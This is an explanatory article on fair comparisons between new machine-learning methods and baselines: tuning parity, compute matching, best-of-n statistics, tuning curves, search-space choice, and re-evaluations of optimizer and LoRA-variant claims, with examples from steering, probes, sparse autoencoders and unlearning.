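# Tuning parity and compute matching between new methods and baselines

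## What does a fair comparison between a new method and a baseline require?

Machine learning researchers usually compare a new method with a baseline, an existing or simple method that shows what people could already do. They run both on the same task and report an improvement if the new method scores higher. This result can mislead, because most methods have settings, and a mediocre method with good settings can beat a better method with poor ones. Tuning parity means that each method had a comparable chance to reach its best settings. A compute-matched comparison also allows each method the same amount of computation.

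Suppose a team has invented a way to train a language model to refuse requests for help with breaking into computers. The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. The team tries its own method with fifty different settings and keeps the best result. For the baseline, it downloads public code and runs it once with the default settings. The model trained with the new method refuses 84% of the harmful requests, and the baseline model refuses 79%. The five-point difference could come from the new method or from the forty-nine extra attempts, since the best of fifty scores will usually beat a single one.

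The settings in this example are hyperparameters, which are values that the experimenter chooses and the model does not learn. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. A trial is one configuration of hyperparameters that the team runs and scores. The search space is the set of values that a search may try, and the tuning budget is the number of trials or the computation they use. The example's budget of one trial is unusual, while fifty is ordinary. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) uses 30 trials per search and describes this as in line with common practice. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) recommends 25 to 50 as a compromise, since 200 trials per algorithm and dataset would take too much computation for many evaluations.

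The team also needs three separate sets of data. It trains on the training data, scores each trial on the validation data, and uses the test data only at the end, to get the number it publishes. If it picked the best of the fifty trials by test score, part of that score would be due to luck on those particular test items. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, kept the three sets strictly apart and also drew the validation and test data from different distributions, to avoid fitting their settings to the kind of data they tested on. This separation is harder to maintain with small datasets. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) had five training images per concept, too few to split again, so it chose hyperparameters on the training data itself.

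Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, compiled practical rules from a research network that studies how to select and configure algorithms. They say a baseline should get the same treatment as the method under study, including any hand tuning. The search space should contain the known default values and be broad enough to include the best ones, which they concede is difficult for anyone who does not know the field. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, makes a similar demand in a survey of optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, but adds that the bias can also work against the new method. Most new optimizers are compared with AdamW, the standard one, and if researchers reuse AdamW's settings for a new optimizer, it may look worse than it is.

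### What can be unequal

The number of trials is the easiest inequality to see, but there are others:

- Number of trials: the new method gets fifty configurations and the baseline gets one.
- Width of the search space: both methods get fifty trials, but one learning rate ranges over a factor of 10,000 and the other over a factor of two.
- Training compute: a default run of the method in *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) costs 23.7% more than the plain training it competes with, a difference that the paper handles with a separate comparison at equal cost.
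- Inference compute, meaning the computation that a trained model uses when it answers: one method draws ten answers and takes the most common, while the baseline answers once.
- Labelled data: the new method learns from 1,000 labelled examples and the baseline from 100.
- Quality of the code: AdamW has fast, mature implementations, as Ranganath notes, and a new optimizer may have only a prototype, so a stopwatch measures the programming as well as the algorithm.
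- Familiarity: the inventors have watched their own method fail for a year and know which settings to avoid, but they first ran the baseline last week.

Systems given equal budgets can still use different amounts of time. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three automated machine-learning systems that were all set to the same time budget. For two of them, the setting was a hard limit on running time. The third, the researchers' own system, checked it only when deciding whether to continue its loop, and so could run past it. The paper recommends reporting the time each system actually took alongside the time it was allowed. Researchers also disagree about which of these quantities should be equal when they cannot all be.

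### Steering, probes, sparse autoencoders and unlearning

Many of the disputed comparisons in AI safety concern four techniques, three of which (steering, probes and sparse autoencoders) work with a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation vector, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input.

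Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to these activations while the model runs. The weights stay as they were:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering coefficient, which scales v. A common way to compute v is to take the difference between a layer's average activations on texts that express a concept and on texts that do not. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, count 14 hyperparameters in the whole procedure. These include the number of text pairs, the method of extracting the vector, the layers and token positions where it is applied, and α, for which they try ten values. They use 456 labelled examples, 256 to compute the vector and 200 to choose the settings, so counting only the examples used to compute the vector would leave out almost half.

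The coefficient usually gets the most attention, because steering does little when it is too low and damages the text when it is too high. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, generate text at 14 strengths for each concept, pick the best strength on five instructions and score it on five others. They search over a "steering factor", which they multiply by the concept's largest recorded activation to get α. Steering is usually compared with fine-tuning and prompting (asking the model in words). Fine-tuning requires choosing a learning rate and a number of passes over the data. Prompting requires choosing a wording, and one wording may work much better than another. Eimer and colleagues say that prompts are hard to optimise automatically but still deserve scrutiny comparable to that given to hyperparameters.

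A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to detect that a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a total above some threshold counts as a detection. The experimenter chooses the layer, the type of classifier, the threshold, the strength of regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small), and a way of pooling the scores of many tokens into one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) considered three types of probe, three choices of token position and six regularization weights. A full search would have needed 54 trials at every layer, so the researchers tuned in stages, first narrowing the layers to five. The natural baseline is to ask a language model the same question directly. *Activation Probes Surface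 Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compares a probe, tuned over layers, four pooling rules and three regularization strengths, with the same model's yes-or-no answer to a prompt. Probes can also be used for steering. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) trains a probe to recognise a concept and then uses the direction it has learned as the steering vector.

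A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can name. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into feature strengths f(x), most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them. In the variant they use, training minimises

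‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active feature. The hyperparameters include the number of features (about 16,000 or 65,000 in their main experiments), the target number of active features (80 or 160), the learning rate, and the layer and place in the model where the SAE attaches. Architectures also differ. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs across five architectures, six sparsity levels and three models.

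Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so many researchers download one and inherit these choices. They still have to decide which features to use. For steering, they add one feature's direction to the activations. He and colleagues looked for refusal features with a single example, a request for hacking instructions followed by a refusal, and noted which features were active most often and most strongly on the refusal's tokens. For classification, researchers can train a probe on SAE features. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) fits a linear probe to the k features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, so k is another hyperparameter.

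Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The forget set contains the material to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning relative to the model that would result from training on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model for every deletion takes too much compute, so practical methods adjust the existing weights. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) explain gradient ascent as training in reverse, which raises the model's error on the forget set. This can ruin unrelated abilities, so many methods add a term that preserves performance on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead trains the model to prefer the forget-set answers less.

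The main hyperparameters of unlearning are the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the weight of the retain term. Because unlearning aims to forget some data while retaining other data, the team also needs a rule for choosing the best trial. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* selects the trial whose average score on retain data exceeds its average score on forget data by the most. Implementations of the same method can also differ. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenUnlearning* that two popular benchmarks use different formulations of NPO.

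### What a win can show

Developers rely on such comparisons when they decide how to protect a model against misuse. Google DeepMind used the findings of Kramár and colleagues when it deployed probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The obvious alternative was a second language model that checked each request. This could have doubled the cost, whereas a probe adds little to that because it reuses activations the first model already computes. A fair comparison required a decent prompt for the second model, and the team tried eight others before keeping its original one. If the team had prompted the second model carelessly, it might have deployed the weaker safeguard without knowing. A funder who backs steering research because it beat prompting, or a company that trusts an unlearning method to remove dangerous knowledge because it beat fine-tuning, could be misled in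 the same way if the baseline was poorly tuned.

In the fifty-to-one example, the team can reasonably claim that its configuration is better, because its chosen settings scored higher than the baseline's defaults on that test. That may be enough for an engineer who has to choose one of the two and will never tune either. To claim that the underlying idea is better, the team must also give the baseline a fair chance to reach its best settings and have some evidence of which part of the new method produces the gain. Researchers usually get this evidence from an ablation, in which they remove one component and run the rest again.

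Eimer and colleagues list "our method outperforms all baselines" among the common pitfalls in choosing a hypothesis, because "better" is too vague to test without specifying where, how and why. For example, an optimizer can need fewer training tokens than AdamW and still take longer to train the model. When a paper introduces a method, readers nearly always want to know about the idea behind it. Few will reuse the exact configuration, since a new model or task will probably need different settings.

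## How can unequal tuning make a method win when it is no better?

Extra tuning trials alone can make one of two identical methods look better. A short calculation gives the size of the effect.

### The best of many trials

Suppose the team uses random search, drawing each configuration independently from the search space. The score of a trial is then a random number. Let F(x) be its distribution function, the probability that one trial scores x or less. The best of n trials is no higher than x only if all n trials are, and since the trials are independent, their probabilities multiply:

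P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

If one trial in ten beats x, then F(x) = 0.9. The best of five trials fails to beat x 59% of the time, and the best of fifty fails only 0.5% of the time. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) differentiates this expression and derives the expected best score:

E[best of n] = ∫ x · n · f(x) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here f(x) is the density of a single trial's score, which measures how likely scores near x are. The factor n is there because any of the n trials could be the best, and F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 all score lower.

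Suppose a new method and a baseline are identical, and trial scores for both follow a normal distribution with mean 70 and standard deviation 2. If the new method gets 50 trials and the baseline gets 5, their expected best scores are about 74.5 and 72.3. The team can expect to report an improvement of about 2.2 points that comes entirely from the extra trials.

All 55 trials come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. Fifty of them belong to the new method, so it wins with probability 50/55, or about 91%. This holds for every continuous distribution (continuity only rules out ties). If both budgets double, to 100 and 10 trials, the probability stays at 91% and the expected gap shrinks slightly, to 1.9 points. With 50 trials against one, the probability would be 98%, although a baseline run at its default settings has a better chance than this implies, because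 defaults are usually better than a random draw.

### Lucky scores and better settings

A trial can score highly on the validation data because its settings are good or because it was lucky. Running more trials produces both better settings and luckier scores, but only the improvement from better settings carries over to fresh test data.

Suppose first that the settings make no difference. Every configuration has a true score of 70, and the standard deviation of 2 comes entirely from the small validation set. The new method's best validation score is still about 74.5, and the baseline's is about 72.3. When the team scores the two chosen models on new test data, both average 70, and each method wins half the time.

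Suppose instead that the validation set is so large that luck doesn't affect the scores, and the standard deviation of 2 reflects real differences between configurations. The true scores of the best configurations are now about 74.5 for the new method and 72.3 for the baseline. Retesting on fresh data will give about the same scores, and the new method still wins 91% of the time. The new method's model really is better, but the baseline would also have reached about 74.5 with 45 more trials.

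In most experiments, both luck and real differences contribute to the variance. If they contribute equally, half of the gap remains on test data, so the expected test scores are 72.2 and 71.2. But a lucky random seed, which determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, can produce a model that really is better, even on test data. That advantage disappears when someone retrains the model with the same settings and another seed.

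The luck is often small in practice. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* measured it by training 36,000 models on image and language tasks. In each search, the researchers chose one configuration by validation score and one by test score from the same trials, then compared the two on the test set. For 20 of 24 pairings of architecture and benchmark, the average advantage from choosing by test score was smaller than the variation between runs. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the two configurations were the same almost half the time. The ranking of models also barely changed when the researchers tuned all of them on the test set. But every model got the same number of trials, so these results do not extend to unequal search.

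*Winning by Peeking* separates the effect of extra computing time from the effect of choosing a model by test score. The researchers' own system ran for a median of 120 seconds on a 60-second budget, and it picked its best model by test score. When they corrected both faults, its win rate against two competitors fell from 59.4% to 34.3% on the datasets they reran. Choosing by test score accounted for 4.8 percentage points of that fall, and the extra computing time accounted for most of the rest. Test-set luck added only 0.27 points of accuracy, about a fifth of what a standard formula for independent scores predicts. The scores were not independent because all the candidates faced the same test items. A difficult item lowered all their scores together, so this shared noise could not help one candidate beat another.

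More search can also make the final model worse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed a large collection of tuning experiments and found that in about 10% of cases the search chose a configuration that generalised worse than the default or the first one tried. In *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026), which tunes models for tabular data, the average score rose until the search had tried 500 to 750 random configurations, but was slightly lower after 4,000 because the search was overfitting the validation data. So a far larger tuning budget does not always help a method, at least when the validation set is small.

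### Tuning curves

A published best score doesn't show how many trials produced it. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed plotting the expected best validation score, which they call expected validation performance, against the number of trials. The resulting plot is a tuning curve. Drawing it needs no extra training, because a team can use the scores from trials it has already run to estimate what the best score would have been after fewer trials.

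Their estimator sorts the B scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B, and computes

V = Σ vᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

with i running from 1 to B. The fraction i/B is the share of trials that scored vᵢ or less, so it stands in for the unknown F. The bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n draws from the list.

Researchers can also use the curve to estimate the tuning budget behind an old result. Dodge and colleagues reran four models from the paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To match the published scores in expectation, the simplest baseline needed 2 trials and the paper's own model needed 20. A well-known question-answering model needed 55 trials, or 18 days on a GPU, and Dodge and colleagues suspected that the original team had tuned it extensively by hand.

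Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator is too low on average because it can count the same trial twice. For example, if three trials score 60, 70 and 80, the formula estimates the best of two trials by averaging the higher score over all possible pairs, including those that repeat a trial, which gives 74.4. Two real trials would be separate, so the unbiased estimator that Tang and colleagues recommend uses only pairs of different trials. The higher scores in those pairs are 70, 80 and 80, which average 76.7. In one case from their simulations based on real tuning results, with 25 trials per model, the bias led the original estimator, on average, to rank a simple network above a recurrent one that was actually better.

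They also criticised the bootstrap, the usual way of computing error bars, which repeatedly resamples the observed trials. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time once n reached 20. A resample can never include a score higher than the best observed score, and the curve depends on those high scores.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that the original estimator is biased but still defended it. They simulated thousands of searches and found that the unbiased estimator varied most from one search to the next, while the original had the smallest average squared error. They then ran 100 trials each for a convolutional network and a simpler classifier, and repeatedly drew smaller samples of 15 to 30 trials. The unbiased estimator led to the wrong choice of model more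 often than the original did. Because this test used every trial in each drawn sample (n = B), the unbiased estimate was the best score observed, so the result is also evidence against the common practice of comparing two best scores.

Neither estimator helps much when there are too few trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two samples of 25 trials from the data Tang and colleagues used. In one sample, the recurrent network overtook the simple one after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator. In the other, it never did, yet a reader shown only one of the plots would have had no reason to doubt it.

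They solve this by putting a confidence band around the whole curve. They first compute upper and lower limits for F that hold at every score simultaneously with a chosen probability. Raising both limits to the power k gives limits for the distribution of the best score in k trials, from which they read off limits for the median. They prefer the median to the mean because a rare, very high score can change the mean a lot. If the trials come from random search and the scores are continuous, the band contains the entire true median curve with exactly the chosen probability.

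The bands need a lot of data. At 80% confidence, bounding the first k trials of the curve took about 6.25 × k trials, so a team with 50 trials learns something about the first eight. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, get further by assuming a shape for the curve. Near the best settings, they argue, the loss (an error score, where lower is better) forms a smooth bowl. Without noise, the probability that a random trial has a loss of y or less is then

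F(y) = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

where α is the best achievable loss, β is the upper end of the fitted range, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which is at most the number being tuned. They add normally distributed noise for random seeds. They tested this on 1,024 configurations in each of three settings: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a text classifier and training an image classifier. It fitted the best 34% to 57% of the scores, depending on the setting. With only 48 trials, the new bands extended beyond the 48th, whereas the earlier kind became useless after 8.

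The formula also implies that a small budget is most harmful to methods with many settings that matter. Without noise, the typical distance between the best loss found and α shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/γ). Ten times as many trials cut the distance to a tenth if γ is 2, but only to about half if γ is 6, so a method with many settings that matter keeps improving long after a simpler one has levelled off.

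Researchers have begun to use these tools in ordinary comparisons. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) uses tuning curves with 70% bands to compare a fixed list of five configurations with random search. On most of its tasks, random search needed at least three times as many trials to match the list. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which compares the optimizers AdamW and Muon, averages its tuning curve over 10,000 random orders of the same 23 candidate settings. It warns that earlier results had guided the choice of some candidates, so the curve describes only those 23 settings and does not predict how a new search would go.

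### When the curves cross

Equal budgets do not guarantee a single answer. Suppose that a baseline is easy to tune, with trial scores that have mean 72 and standard deviation 1, while the new method keeps its mean of 70 and standard deviation of 2. The expected best scores are:

| Trials for each method | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
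| 27 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 50 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| 100 | 74.5 | 75.0 |

If one team gives both methods ten tuning trials and another gives both a hundred, they will probably find different winners, even though each comparison is fair at its own budget.

Dodge and colleagues found this pattern in a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, beat a convolutional network with fewer than 10 trials but lost to it with more. They also compared three ways of representing words, this time measuring the budget in hours and days. An older set of fixed word vectors was best for budgets under two hours. Between about six hours and a day, ELMo, a pretrained language model, was best with its weights frozen. With ten days, fine-tuning ELMo was better. An earlier paper had concluded that freezing was better, which was right for the middle budget.

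In a newer example, *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compares search strategies themselves. Of three tested on a public benchmark, the one that ranked first with a budget of 20 evaluations ranked last with 100. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, the results varied by type of task. On tasks with discrete actions, the ranking of the algorithms settled within 10 to 25 trials while scores kept rising. On continuous-control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, scores had mostly levelled off after 25 to 50 trials but the ranking was still changing, so a plateau in scores is poor evidence that the ranking is final.

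Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, giving it more trials would not change the conclusion. A baseline's win with 5 trials against a new method's 50 is therefore quite informative. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

### How the search space can decide the winner

A tuning curve depends on the search space as well as the method. Lourie and colleagues concede in their paper on confidence bands that any model tunes quickly if the search space is small enough. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the choice of search space can reverse a conclusion.

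Cooper and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment that trained an image classifier with several optimizers. Adam adapts its step size to each weight, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a variant with momentum do not. The original search varied the learning rate but left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and Adam did worse than the others. When Cooper and colleagues also tuned ε, a constant that Adam adds to a denominator and that most people never change, Adam did as well as the others. The error bars were small in both experiments, so both conclusions would have passed a significance test even though they contradict each other. Such a test measures variation within a search space and doesn't account for how that space was chosen.

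To make the problem precise, they imagine a demon that wants to mislead a researcher. The demon may run any searches it likes, with any search spaces and seeds, delete the results it dislikes and hand over the rest. It only has a limited expected running time, t. They write ◊ₜ p for "the demon can bring about p within time t" and B p for "the researcher concludes p". A way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception if, for every claim p,

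¬(◊ₜ B p ∧ ◊ₜ B ¬p)

If the demon can get the researcher to conclude p, it must not also be able to get the researcher to conclude the opposite. The demon represents the worst case, but an honest researcher who picks a search space out of habit can be misled in the same way by accident.

Their general remedy is a more sceptical researcher, who concludes p only if an ordinary researcher would conclude p from the results and no search within time t could have led the ordinary researcher to ¬p. This works because the demon cannot make the sceptic conclude both p and ¬p. If it can make the sceptic conclude p, then no search within time t leads the ordinary researcher to ¬p, and the sceptic could conclude ¬p only if such a search existed.

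Nobody can check every possible search, so they also offer a practical version. The researcher runs K × R random trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if all R groups support it. They prove that this is safe if the permitted search distributions are similar enough and R is at least √(t · exp(γK)/K), where γ limits how much the distributions may differ and is unrelated to the γ in the loss formula above. The required number of groups grows only with the square root of t, the demon's time, but exponentially with γK. The number of trials is therefore practical only when the permitted search spaces are very similar, and the two in the Adam example were very different.

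When they returned to that example, they required only a large majority of the 10,000 subsamples to agree, rather than all of them. About 79% supported the conclusion that SGD does not beat Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would accept this conclusion, while one who requires 80% would conclude nothing. The defence prevents contradictory conclusions but does not guarantee that the accepted one is true.

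In this example, the search for ε ended up between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². At values that large, Adam's adaptive scaling almost disappears, leaving something very close to SGD with momentum. The wider search space let Adam match its competitors partly by making it behave like them, so the result is weak evidence about whether adaptive step sizes help. Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to explain how they chose the search space and to widen it until performance starts to worsen at the edges.

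### Chance differences between equal searches

Even with the same budget and the same search space, two searches will find different settings. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much this and other sources of randomness change results on five tasks covering images, text and protein binding, varying one source at a time. The choice of examples for the training and test data had the largest effect. To isolate tuning, they held everything else fixed and ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each of several search methods. The results varied about as much as when they changed the initial weights, which is the source of variation that papers most often report. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

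*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found that hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds did. This is compatible with the result from Bouthillier and colleagues because they compared the winners of complete searches, whereas *JumpStart* compared individual configurations, including bad ones that a search of 200 trials usually avoids.

Ideally, a team would repeat the entire process many times, with new data splits, new seeds and a new search each time. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours per task to do this 100 times. Running one search, keeping its settings and randomising everything else took 21 hours and was much more reliable than changing only the initial weights. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) found that, in a simulated regression task with 12 candidate settings per search, additional data splits made estimates more precise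 whether or not the models were tuned.

Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often common ways of declaring a winner lead to the wrong conclusion. Comparing one run of each method produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. They recommend estimating the probability that one method beats the other in a random repetition, and calling the first method better only if that probability is clearly above one half and could plausibly reach 75%. This rule produced a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements.

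The test assumes that both methods were tuned fairly. In the example of 50 trials against 5, if the differences between configurations are real, the new method wins 91% of repetitions. It would pass the 75% threshold even though it is identical to the baseline.

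## How often have published gains shrunk once the baseline was tuned?

When researchers have gone back to a published comparison and tuned the baseline properly, the gain has usually shrunk, and often it has disappeared. An early case comes from language modelling. In 2017, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned the LSTM, the standard network for processing text before transformers replaced it. As Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning Rate Matters*, they traced two published improvements on the LSTM to more careful tuning, and the plain LSTM came out best. Similar results followed in other fields:

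- Image generation: Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) tried 100 configurations of each of several generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by fooling a second network. Most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from 2014.
- Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together: recent papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found only marginal improvements.
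- Domain generalization, which aims at models that still work on a new kind of data: Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found no method that beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

Two recent re-evaluations, of optimizers and of a popular fine-tuning method, show in more detail how this happens.

### Optimizers for language models

Many papers since 2023 have proposed optimizers that supposedly train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet most developers still use AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested ten alternatives against it on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that the usual baseline was weak. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe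 made AdamW about twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

They began their own tuning with settings close to those each optimizer's inventors had used. They varied one hyperparameter over a grid while holding the others fixed, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They did this for every optimizer at six combinations of model size and amount of data. In one AdamW run, a longer warmup (the period at the start when the learning rate rises) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch size lowered it to 3.263.

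A full search of this kind would have cost too much for larger models. For six more combinations, they therefore retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. AdamW had four of these, while Muon had only the learning rate. They then fitted a formula to all twelve combinations,

h(N, D) = αN^(−A) · D^(−B) + β

where h is the best value of a hyperparameter, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. This predicted the settings for 1.2 billion parameters. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss it found.

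They measured speed in tokens. For each model size, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of data and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. If Muon reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.3.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest ones, including Muon, SOAP and Kron, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of rescaling each weight separately. Their speedup fell from 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, these optimizers no longer improved benchmark performance. After 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% across ten benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98%. Even in good implementations, matrix optimizers can add almost 10% to the computation for each step, so a speedup of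 1.1 in tokens might save hardly any time.

SOAP's inventors were among the few who ran a separate search for the baseline's settings. They claimed a speedup of 1.4, which Wen and colleagues note was among the claims closest to their own measurements. The inventors of Sophia, another optimizer, also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

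Wen and colleagues show that giving every optimizer the same settings, as many papers do to be fair, does not make a comparison fair. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. With the conventional value of 0.1, Kron would have lost its advantage over AdamW. The margins between optimizers are also small enough that a modest tuning error can change their ranking. In one experiment, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value removed its lead over Mars, another optimizer.

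The decline with model size is more controversial than the other results. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) responded to an earlier version of the study by arguing that the larger models may have had the wrong settings. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then used theoretical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for wider and deeper models. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo (another matrix optimizer) stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the small model's settings, the advantage quickly vanished. When they adjusted Muon by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1.

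Speedups are this fragile because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If the loss L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, then a small change in loss corresponds to a change in compute of

dC/C = −(1/α) · dL/L

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, so slightly bad settings can create or hide a 1.4x speedup.

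It is unclear which group is right about larger models. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW, which is weaker evidence that Muon's were equally good. Qiu and colleagues checked theirs for all four optimizers by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and found nothing better. But they used smaller batches, different data and only about 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues used up to eight times as many. Both groups found that the speedups over a tuned AdamW were real but at most about 1.4 times, well below 2.

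### Variants of LoRA

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Many people instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a layer has the weight matrix W and receives the input x, its output becomes

h = Wx + γBAx

where γ is a scaling factor and only A and B are trained. If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, and the rank r is much smaller than m or n. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have about 131,000 at rank 16.

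Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA. Plain LoRA starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. PiSSA starts instead with the largest components of W, and its paper reported a gain of around 10% on a test of school mathematics. DoRA learns the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, and its paper reported gains of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning. LoFT, which changes the optimizer, supposedly added another 40.0% to that.

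Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then compared nine variants with plain LoRA, using four language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and tasks in mathematics, commonsense reasoning, coding and instruction following. They tried four learning rates for every factor of ten, over a range wide enough to include each method's best value. For some models, they also varied the batch size from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256. To save compute, they tested all ten methods only on the smallest model and five on the larger ones.

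The following accuracies, in percent, are for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, with a rank of 128 and a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 9.19 | 11.25 | 13.67 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 17.66 | 19.56 | 20.68 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 19.87 | 17.93 | 15.53 |
| Best for each method | 20.46 | 20.82 | 20.03 | 20.68 |

PiSSA beats LoRA by 4.55 points when both use the lowest of these rates, but LoRA wins by 4.30 when both use the highest. A team that ran only one of these comparisons could truthfully say it had treated the methods identically. With the best rate for each method, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points, well below the standard deviation of about 0.8 across three training runs.

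The other models gave similar results. On the smallest, all ten methods finished within 0.84 points of each other. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was 0.43 points for mathematics and 1.75 for coding, and on the largest it was 1.81 for mathematics. Rank mattered a little. PiSSA was up to 1.67 points worse than LoRA at low ranks and 0.33 points better at rank 256, while DoRA was up to 1.1 points better than LoRA at rank 8. Testing only one rank could therefore make a gain or a loss look like a general result.

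Lee and colleagues explain the different learning rates by the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes θ to

(1 − ηλ)θ

This reaches the minimum in one step if η = 1/λ, and it moves further away with each step if η is greater than 2/λ. The largest curvature in any direction therefore limits the learning rate. This curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

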